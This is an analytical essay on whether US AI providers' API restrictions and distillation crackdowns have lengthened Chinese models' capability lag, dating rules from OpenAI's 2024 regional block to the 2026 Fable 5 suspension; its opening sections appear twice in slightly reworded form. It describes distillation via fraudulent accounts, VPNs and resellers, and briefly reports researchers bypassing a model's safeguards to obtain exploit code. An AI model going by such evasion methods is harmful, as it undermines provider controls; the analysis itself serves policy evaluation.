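# Whether restrictions on API access have lengthened the lag of Chinese AI models

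## What has to be shown before a longer lag can be blamed on API restrictions

OpenAI, Anthropic and other US companies sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive text in reply. The model itself stays on the provider's servers. Since 2024 these companies have limited who can buy access and how much of a model's reasoning the API returns with an answer, partly to prevent distillation by Chinese developers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

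Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months in data up to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. By November 2026, press reports were warning of a longer lag and blaming it in part on the crackdown on distillation. The reports may be right, but a lag can grow for many reasons, and anyone who attributes the growth to API restrictions has to establish several separate things first.

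### Who is involved and what they have at stake

The US providers that matter most here are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers of distilling these companies' models on a large scale, as MeriTalk reported:

- DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute
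- Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models
- MiniMax, maker of the M2.7 model
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the Qwen models
- StepFun, a Shanghai start-up

China's Commerce Ministry says that the US accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Many flagship Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models closed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), so a developer who wants to learn from those models has to use an API or another hosted product.

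US companies have to decide whether the restrictions are worthwhile. Identity checks and country blocks put off honest customers as well as distillers, and if the distillers get in anyway, the provider has lost those customers for nothing. Governments also have to decide where to put their effort. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the White House's warning in April 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since threatened sanctions. Punishing theft may be reason enough for sanctions, but if the aim is to preserve a technical lead, it matters a lot whether cutting off access slows anyone down. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that it does. He argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that fully restricting distillation seems almost impossible and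 that restricting chip sales would have far more impact.

The answer also affects how we judge the chip controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that observers wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that chip controls fail, when much of that progress came from American models. Anthropic supports those controls and sells such models, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is still worth testing.

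### How distillation works

Distillation in the strict sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, trains a weaker model (the student) to match the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) assigns to possible outputs. An API doesn't give customers the information this requires. What people now call distillation is cruder, as Lambert points out in Interconnects. It takes four steps to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them.

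1. The developer chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants. Anthropic describes variations on one data-analysis prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores each answer next to its prompt.
3. It filters the results, throwing out errors and duplicates and sometimes using another model to score what remains.
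4. It trains the student on the surviving pairs, usually by supervised fine-tuning.

The last step has a simple mathematical form, which *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) sets out for an experiment with 4,000 teacher answers. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

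where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's answer and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to that answer. A smaller sum means that the teacher's answers have become more probable outputs of the student. At no point does the developer need the teacher's parameters.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

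Developers can also use a teacher model for tasks other than writing answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists cleaning training data and grading the student's own attempts at a problem. After the provider closes the account, a developer can still use stored answers, but having the teacher grade new attempts requires access during training.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, according to LawAI. The dispute is about developers who distil a provider's models at scale, against its terms, through accounts they should not have.

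API access appeals to a follower mostly because it saves compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less compute can pay a US provider to do part of the computing, then reuse each answer as often as it likes. It also avoids hiring experts to write solutions by hand.

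Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can greatly improve a narrow skill. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.43% after training on questions and answers without the working. On MATH, a harder set, the worked solutions brought it to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11.25% without the working. The benefit therefore varied widely even between two maths tests, and a small model that starts near zero is a poor guide to how much Moonshot or DeepSeek would gain. Epoch AI's broader estimate, which it calls weak, is that distillation may let a follower reach similar capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

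### From a rule to a longer lag

For API restrictions to have lengthened the lag, five things must have happened in order: a provider announced a restriction, usable access fell, the student model lost training data that its developer could not replace, its capability therefore grew more slowly, and the measured lag lengthened. Much of the public argument goes straight from the announcement to the lag, skipping the most uncertain steps. Even if each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happened would be only about one in three.

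The announcement is the easiest to check, because providers publish their rules. The timing needs more care. A developer first collects answers, then trains on them, and only then releases a model, so the effect of a rule may take months to appear. Anthropic, for example, says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the model in training had been released. If Chinese models started falling further behind before the rule took effect, or if the rule only formalized a block that the provider already enforced, the rule does not explain the longer lag.

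Developers may be able to use a model even when they are not permitted to. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet in February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. These are the accuser's own counts, and a higher count can reflect more traffic or better detection. Prices and failure rates at resellers, which sell access to customers the provider does not serve, would be better evidence. If Chinese developers can buy as much access as before at about the same price, the restriction has not limited their access in practice.

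Access can also fall for reasons unrelated to a provider's rules. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays two explanations from the press: he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and he thought that replicating Claude would never let ByteDance overtake it. A drop in ByteDance's use of Claude after that ban would look the same in the provider's traffic data as a drop caused by a successful block.

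A developer that loses Claude might also replace it by switching to another US model or a Chinese open-weight one, buying logs of other people's conversations, or paying human experts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of experts for this work and that developers prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. CNAS, however, concludes that China's expert-data industry is underdeveloped, which suggests that developers depend on US models. I think these views conflict less than they seem to, because the essay concerns what China could build and CNAS describes what it has now.

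## What has to be shown before a longer lag can be blamed on API restrictions

OpenAI, Anthropic and other US companies sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive text in reply. The model stays on the provider's servers. Since 2024 these companies have tightened limits on who may buy access and on how much of a model's reasoning the API returns with an answer. They did this partly to stop Chinese developers from using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

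Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months in data up to December 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. By November 2026, press reports were warning of a longer lag and blaming it in part on the crackdown on distillation. That may be right, but a lag can grow for many reasons, and anyone attributing the growth to API restrictions has to establish several separate things first.

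### Who is involved and what they have at stake

The US providers that matter most here are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers of distilling these companies' models on a large scale, as MeriTalk reported:

- DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute
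- Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models
- MiniMax, maker of the M2.7 model
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the Qwen models
- StepFun, a Shanghai start-up

China's Commerce Ministry says that the US accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Many flagship Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains, so a developer who wants to learn from those models has to use an API or another hosted product.

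US companies have to decide whether the restrictions are worthwhile. Identity checks and country blocks put off honest customers along with distillers, and if the distillers get in anyway, the provider has lost those customers for nothing. Governments also have to decide where to put their effort. In April 2026 the White House warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, according to a Reuters investigation, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Punishing theft may be reason enough for sanctions, but if the aim is to preserve a technical lead, it matters a great deal whether cutting off access slows anyone down. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects' *How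 much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that fully restricting distillation seems almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more impact.

The answer also affects how one judges the chip controls. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic argued that observers wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, when a significant part of that progress came from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it supports the controls and sells the models in question, but the claim is still worth testing.

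### How distillation works

Distillation in the strict sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, trains a weaker model (the student) to match the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) assigns to possible outputs. An API doesn't give customers the information this requires. As Lambert points out in Interconnects, people now use the term for a cruder, four-step process in which developers collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them.

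1. The developer chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants. Anthropic describes variations on one data-analysis prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores each answer next to its prompt.
3. It filters the results, throwing out errors and duplicates and sometimes using another model to score what remains.
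4. It trains the student on the surviving pairs, usually by supervised fine-tuning.

The last step has a simple mathematical form, which *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) sets out for an experiment with 4,000 teacher answers. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

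where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's answer and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to that answer. A smaller sum means that the teacher's answers have become more probable outputs of the student. At no point does the developer need the teacher's parameters.

The Straits Times reports that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

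Developers can also use a teacher for tasks besides writing answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists cleaning training data and grading the student's own attempts at a problem. If the provider closes the account, the developer can still use the answers it has stored, but it can no longer have the teacher grade new attempts during training.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and according to LawAI, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. The dispute is about developers who distil another company's models at scale, against its terms, through accounts they should not have.

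API access appeals to a follower mostly because it saves compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with a much smaller compute budget can pay a US provider to do part of the computing, then reuse each answer as often as it likes. It also avoids hiring experts to write solutions by hand.

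Distillation can produce large gains on a narrow skill. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, while training on bare questions and answers raised it to only 3.43%. On MATH, a harder set, it scored between 12% and 16% with worked solutions and 11.25% with bare answers. The benefit therefore varies widely even between two maths tests, and results from a tiny model that starts near zero are a poor guide to what Moonshot or DeepSeek would gain. Epoch AI gives a broader estimate, which it calls weak, that distillation may let a follower reach similar capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

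### From a rule to a longer lag

For API restrictions to have lengthened the lag, five things must have happened in order: a provider announced a restriction, usable access fell, the student model lost training data that its developer could not replace, the student's capability therefore grew more slowly, and the measured lag lengthened. An argument that goes straight from the announcement to the lag skips the steps where most of the doubt lies. Even if each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happened would be only about one in three.

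The announcement is the easiest to check, because providers publish their rules. The timing needs more care. A developer collects answers, trains on them, and then releases a model, so the effect of a rule may take months to appear. Anthropic, for example, says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Chinese models started falling further behind before the rule took effect, or if the provider was already enforcing the block before it wrote the rule, then the rule can't explain the longer lag.

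Developers may still be able to use a model that they are not permitted to use. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet in February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a September report, it attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Both counts come from the accuser, and a higher count can mean more traffic or better detection. Prices and failure rates at resellers, the intermediaries that sell access to customers whom the provider does not serve, would be better evidence. If Chinese developers can buy as much access as before at about the same price, the restriction has not been effective.

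Use can also fall for reasons unrelated to a provider's rules. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling any outside company's models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays two explanations from the press, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House and that he thought replicating Claude would never let ByteDance overtake it. A drop in use after that ban would look the same in a provider's traffic data as a drop caused by a successful block.

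It also has to be shown that developers can't easily replace the access they lose. A developer that loses Claude might switch to another US model or to a Chinese open-weight one, buy logs of other people's conversations, or pay human experts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of experts who could do this work, and that developers prefer distillation because it is vastly cheaper. CNAS points out that China's industry for expert data is underdeveloped, and infers that developers may depend on US models instead. These views are partly compatible, since China could have enough experts without yet having an industry that puts them to work. Losing access could lengthen the lag if models trained on the substitutes are clearly weaker, or cost so much more that the developer has to train less, but not if switching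 is cheap and quick.

Even if restrictions do cut off the data, it must still be shown how much the loss slows the student model's improvement, and this is where sources disagree most. The three US agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues nearly the opposite, that distilled answers mostly provide a starting point and the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems that software can check and learns from its own successes. DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model that way with no distilled starting data, though less efficiently. Lambert warns in Interconnects that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student worse.

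CNAS replies, in effect, that well-run firms would not go to such trouble for nothing. That is a fair reason to believe there is some benefit, but it doesn't show whether the head start is two weeks or six months. CNAS describes an experiment that would settle the question, which is to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts don't have the starting model or either dataset, and a run at that scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so they have to rely on smaller experiments and on what people inside the developers say.

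If US developers speed up, the lag can grow even though Chinese models improve as fast as before. A change in how models are tested can also change the measured lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. Evidence for a longer lag therefore has to use the same version of a single index and the same way of counting the months throughout.

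### Longer than before, or longer than it would have been

Perfect measurements would still leave two questions that people often run together. Has the lag grown? And is it longer than the counterfactual lag, meaning the lag that would exist now if the providers had never imposed the restrictions? Only the second is about what the restrictions did. The two are related as follows:

$$L_{\text{now}} - L_{\text{before}} = (L_{\text{now}} - L_{\text{without}}) + (L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{before}})$$

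The left side is the observable change. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the restrictions, and the second is the effect of everything else, including chip supply and the pace of US research.

In a hypothetical case, Chinese models start eight months behind and the providers then restrict access. The table gives figures in months for two possible futures.

| What else happens | Lag before | Lag now | Lag now without restrictions | Observed change | Effect of restrictions |
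|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers obtain many more chips | 8 | 6 | 4 | −2 | +2 |
| Chinese developers lose chips, and resellers defeat the restrictions | 8 | 11 | 11 | +3 | 0 |

If Chinese developers got more chips, the lag could shrink by two months even if API restrictions kept it two months longer than it would otherwise have been. A newspaper would probably call the restrictions a failure in that case. The lag could also grow by three months because developers had fewer chips, even if the restrictions had no effect.

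Nobody can observe how far Chinese models would lag without restrictions, so analysts have to estimate it from comparisons, such as between developers or between skills. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs need distilled data more than labs inside big technology groups, which can draw on usage data from sister businesses. If so, a restriction that works should set back Moonshot, an independent lab, more than Alibaba, a big group. Comparisons between skills are harder to interpret. Chinese models come closer to US ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but CNAS concedes that distillation explains this pattern no better than developers choosing to put their limited resources into useful skills.

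Showing that distillation mattered is also not enough to show that restricting it did. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, as The Straits Times reports. Even if the official is right, restrictions that distillers evade would not lengthen the lag.

The claims made in November 2026 face all of these problems. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says the providers' defences have slowed Chinese AI. It also describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November and restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware puts the possible lag at up to nine months and cites both the chip curbs and the distillation crackdown, but a lag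 of that length would be consistent with almost any division of the blame between them.

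## Dating the rules on who may buy access

A before-and-after comparison needs a cutoff date, and most of these rules have more than one candidate. OpenAI warned customers in June 2024 that it would block Chinese traffic and began enforcing the block in July, and any Chinese model trained without that access would have come out months later. The rules also differ in how much they changed. Anthropic's ownership ban ended sales that its terms had allowed, whereas China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries.

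### OpenAI's regional block, July 2024

In late June 2024, developers posted screenshots of an email in which OpenAI said it would take further steps against "API traffic from regions that are not on our supported countries and territories list". The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* reported that the steps would start on 9 July. The list did not include mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

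The emails also went to developers whose own apps passed on requests from those places. One developer used several API keys and couldn't tell which one was causing the trouble. After repeated questions, OpenAI support told the developer that the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. That traffic made up about 5% of the total.

OpenAI had excluded China since it launched ChatGPT but enforced the exclusion unevenly, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The ChatGPT website blocked Chinese internet addresses, while the API often worked from them, with occasional failures. Many developers used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a request comes from, or paid a service to forward their requests. Lu's interviewees said the only change was that OpenAI had made the block official. It therefore newly shut out a fairly small group,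 the people who had been successfully calling the API directly from Chinese addresses.

OpenAI gave no reason for the block. Lu thought OpenAI might be anticipating American regulation, reacting to hackers, or worrying that Chinese developers would use its outputs to improve their own models. The Decoder linked the block to covert propaganda campaigns that OpenAI had recently exposed. Dating the start of a campaign against distillation to July 2024 therefore relies on a guess about OpenAI's motive.

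Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, kept selling access to OpenAI's models in China. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers heard about the block, its official WeChat account published a step-by-step guide to moving OpenAI workloads onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Lu reports that business customers in China applied with their company's details or a work email address and had little trouble getting access. Some said they used the models to train their own. Microsoft told the Chinese outlet Z Finance that such training violated its terms, but the customers' accounts suggest that it was possible in practice. So for at least some time after 9 July, a Chinese company could openly buy access to OpenAI's models from a large American supplier. Lu was writing in the summer of 2024, so her article doesn't establish how long that lasted.

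Chinese developers meanwhile competed for OpenAI's customers. Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers measure usage), 50 million for its GLM-4 model and the rest for GLM-4-Air. Alibaba's Qwen team offered 22 million. Baidu made its flagship ERNIE model free for the first time. Tencent, SenseTime, Moonshot, 01.AI and Baichuan also offered free help with switching. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024), Alibaba priced its Qwen-plus model well below OpenAI's models, and developers who used servers outside China noticed no immediate effect.

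These offers targeted companies building apps on GPT. They did not help a developer that wanted to train its own models on GPT's outputs, since Zhipu could hardly learn from its own GLM-4 what it had hoped to learn from a stronger model. The offers may even have shortened the lag, because each customer who switched brought a Chinese developer revenue and examples of real use. Lu compares the episode with Google's withdrawal from China in 2010, when Baidu's share of the search market rose from under 60% to over 70%. She doubts that app developers were eager to switch, though. They had put up with VPNs and unreliable connections to reach OpenAI, which suggests that they thought the Chinese alternatives were much worse.

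The block was weak overall, so it is unlikely to have caused any change in the lag after July 2024. If the lag stayed the same, that would be little evidence of what a tight restriction can do.

### OpenAI's organisation verification, April 2025

OpenAI's next rule, published on a support page in the week of 7 April 2025, would require customers to obtain "Verified Organization" status to use some future models. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that someone at the organisation had to present a government-issued identity document from a country that OpenAI's API supports. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that not every organisation would be eligible.

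The requirement first mattered on 16 April, when OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. At that time OpenAI sorted API customers into five tiers, and customers moved up as they spent more. A user's notes in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, give the fullest account of what customers could get without verifying:

| Without verification | Tiers 1–3 | Tiers 4–5 |
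|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | No | Yes |
| Reasoning summaries | No | No |
| o3 answers streamed as the model writes them | No | No |

Reasoning summaries condense the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI required the same check for gpt-image-1, its image model. A second thread, *The new “verify your ID” now required on these models for*, has a matching list.

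The rule for the biggest spenders, those in tiers 4 and 5, is less certain. According to an OpenAI help page that a user quoted in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, tiers 4 and 5 could use o3 and o3-pro "with some exceptions", and lower tiers could use them after verification. In *Announcement* (2025), the forum's thread on the o3 launch, a poster wrote that tiers 4 and 5 would not have to verify, but an editor later marked that reply as outdated and incorrect. Another thread's title, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, suggests that some tier 5 customers did have to verify. OpenAI probably tightened the rule in steps after April, but the threads don't show exactly when.

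This matters because a developer collecting training data on a large scale spends a lot. In April 2025 an unverified account that had already reached tier 4 could apparently still buy o3's final answers in bulk. It could not get the reasoning summaries, which may have been more useful to a distiller than the answers. It also could not stream the answers, but this would have made no difference, since the complete answer contains the same text.

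The 90-day limit was a bigger obstacle to anyone who spread requests over many accounts, because one document could verify only about four organisations a year. Verifying 24,000 organisations in a year, about the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic later reported, would have taken roughly 6,000 people's documents. OpenAI has since tightened the limit. The late-2026 version of its *API Organization Verification* limits each individual to one account or organisation, does not mention 90 days, and adds business checks that can include registration and tax records. Customers who fail verification keep the access they already had.

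Verification newly excluded mainly people who had only Chinese identity documents and had been reaching OpenAI through a VPN or a foreign address. They lost access only to the newest models and features. A Chinese citizen living in Singapore might still have qualified, since OpenAI accepts residence permits from supported countries, according to its late-2026 page. The location test on that page applies to the document, and there is no rule about who owns the company, so a Chinese group's overseas subsidiary could verify on the same basis.

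OpenAI's stated purpose was to reduce unsafe use of its models, Singh reported in Business Standard. Outside analysts made the connection to China. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected that OpenAI also wanted to block developers by country and protect its models from intellectual property theft. The supported-country condition makes this plausible, but it is Forrester's inference.

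### Anthropic's ownership ban, September 2025

Chinese companies could get around a country list more easily by opening an office somewhere else. The Financial Times had noticed a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore. Anthropic acknowledged the problem on 4 September 2025 in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), and barred any organisation whose owners put it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever that entity operates.

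The word "includes" makes the rule wider than the headlines suggested. A company can fall under it without reaching 50% if its ownership otherwise puts it under Chinese control. Anthropic does not explain how it counts indirect stakes, and the method can change the result. Suppose a Beijing company holds 60% of a Singapore holding company, which holds 60% of a start-up in Malaysia. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the start-up, which is below the line. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so the general wording about control would seem to cover the start-up anyway. The 50% test concerns ownership by companies, so a Singapore start-up that belongs to Chinese founders personally and to American investors does not obviously fail it.

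The ban took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, and it covers customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. That closes the kind of gap Azure had left in OpenAI's block a year earlier. Some newspapers date the announcement to Friday 5 September, a day later than Anthropic does, but the difference doesn't matter for a measurement in months.

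Anthropic gave national security as its main reason for the ban. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. Its second reason was distillation, which it said such customers "could also potentially" do with Claude. Still, this is the first of the three rules for which the provider named distillation in its announcement. The news agency report in Dawn quotes a description of the ban as the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

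An Anthropic executive estimated the cost in global revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and accepted that competitors would gain some of the business. The Decoder does not give the period the estimate covers. The estimate is still the best available sign that one of these rules ended substantial real use. OpenAI published nothing comparable about its block. Most of the lost revenue presumably came from ordinary work such as writing software, so the figure does not measure the value of lost training data.

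The products that lost Claude are harder to identify. Anthropic named no customers. The Financial Times said that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, which indicates the kind of company at risk but does not show that any particular product lost Claude on a particular date. Comparing companies that lost Claude with those that did not would require those details.

The ban meant that foreign subsidiaries could no longer lawfully buy Claude in their own names. It did nothing directly about accounts that broke the rules anyway, like the fraudulent ones behind the campaigns that Anthropic reported the following February.

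OpenAI and Google did not match Anthropic's ban. In July 2026, ten months after it began, both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. The Pentagon accuses all three parent companies of ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because US controls did not cover these services in Singapore. Chinese technology groups that lost access to Claude could therefore still buy GPT and Gemini through their Singapore offices. OpenAI said that nationality alone should not decide access, though it also appears to have suspended API users linked to Alibaba after detecting possible distillation.

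Google was the most open of the three. It sold in Hong Kong as well as Singapore, and relied on a usage policy that forbids distillation. It answered the criticism by pointing to its safeguards, as Combs (2026) reported in *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*. The Financial Times findings give no date for a Google rule equivalent to Anthropic's, because Google was still selling to the companies such a rule would exclude. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relays a report from The Information, *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, that by December 2026 many Chinese developers had turned to Gemini and Google DeepMind had begun banning suspicious accounts.

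### Identity checks for Claude

Anthropic now asks some Claude users to verify their identity through Persona, the same outside company that OpenAI chose, using a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The version of Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* for individuals lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after the check. A fuller version adds checks on organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address and a registration number.

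These checks are a poor basis for a before-and-after test. Anthropic gives no starting date on either version and says the checks apply to "a few use cases". Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes it as saying a "small number of cases". Anthropic also accepts documents from "most countries", whereas OpenAI requires one from a supported country, so a Chinese passport may not in itself disqualify a user. The checks might still have made fake accounts much more expensive, but the evidence for that would be in the prices resellers charge rather than in the date the checks began.

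### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

The most complete loss of access in this period came from a US government order that no one has linked to distillation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity could use. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received the order to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States.

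Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the case the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

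The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's same-day *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later emerged that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same, but it still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with such risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

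A set of US organisations, around 100 according to Engadget, regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's dated notice is better evidence on this point than The News International, which wrote later in July that US policy still blocked Fable and Mythos.

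The suspension cut off honest customers, distillers and resellers alike, but it was far too short to show up in the lag. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a training programme around it, and distillers could collect answers from Opus 4.8 during the 18-day suspension. The new filter may be the more lasting change. It blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than before, and passes them to Opus 4.8. A developer using Fable 5's answers to train a coding model would therefore have got some answers from a weaker model, though Anthropic tells users when this happens.

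The suspension provides a check on resellers, because anyone who sold access to "Fable 5" between 13 and 30 June was selling something else.

### Which date to use

An analyst could split the record at the announcement, at enforcement, or at the first model whose developer trained it wholly under the new rule. Suppose that a rule eventually adds $\delta$ months to the lag, but only for models released at least $p$ months after the chosen date, because earlier ones used data that their developers had already collected. If the analyst averages the lag over the $W$ months after that date, and models appear at an even pace, the measured increase is

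$$\delta \left(1 - \frac{p}{W}\right)$$

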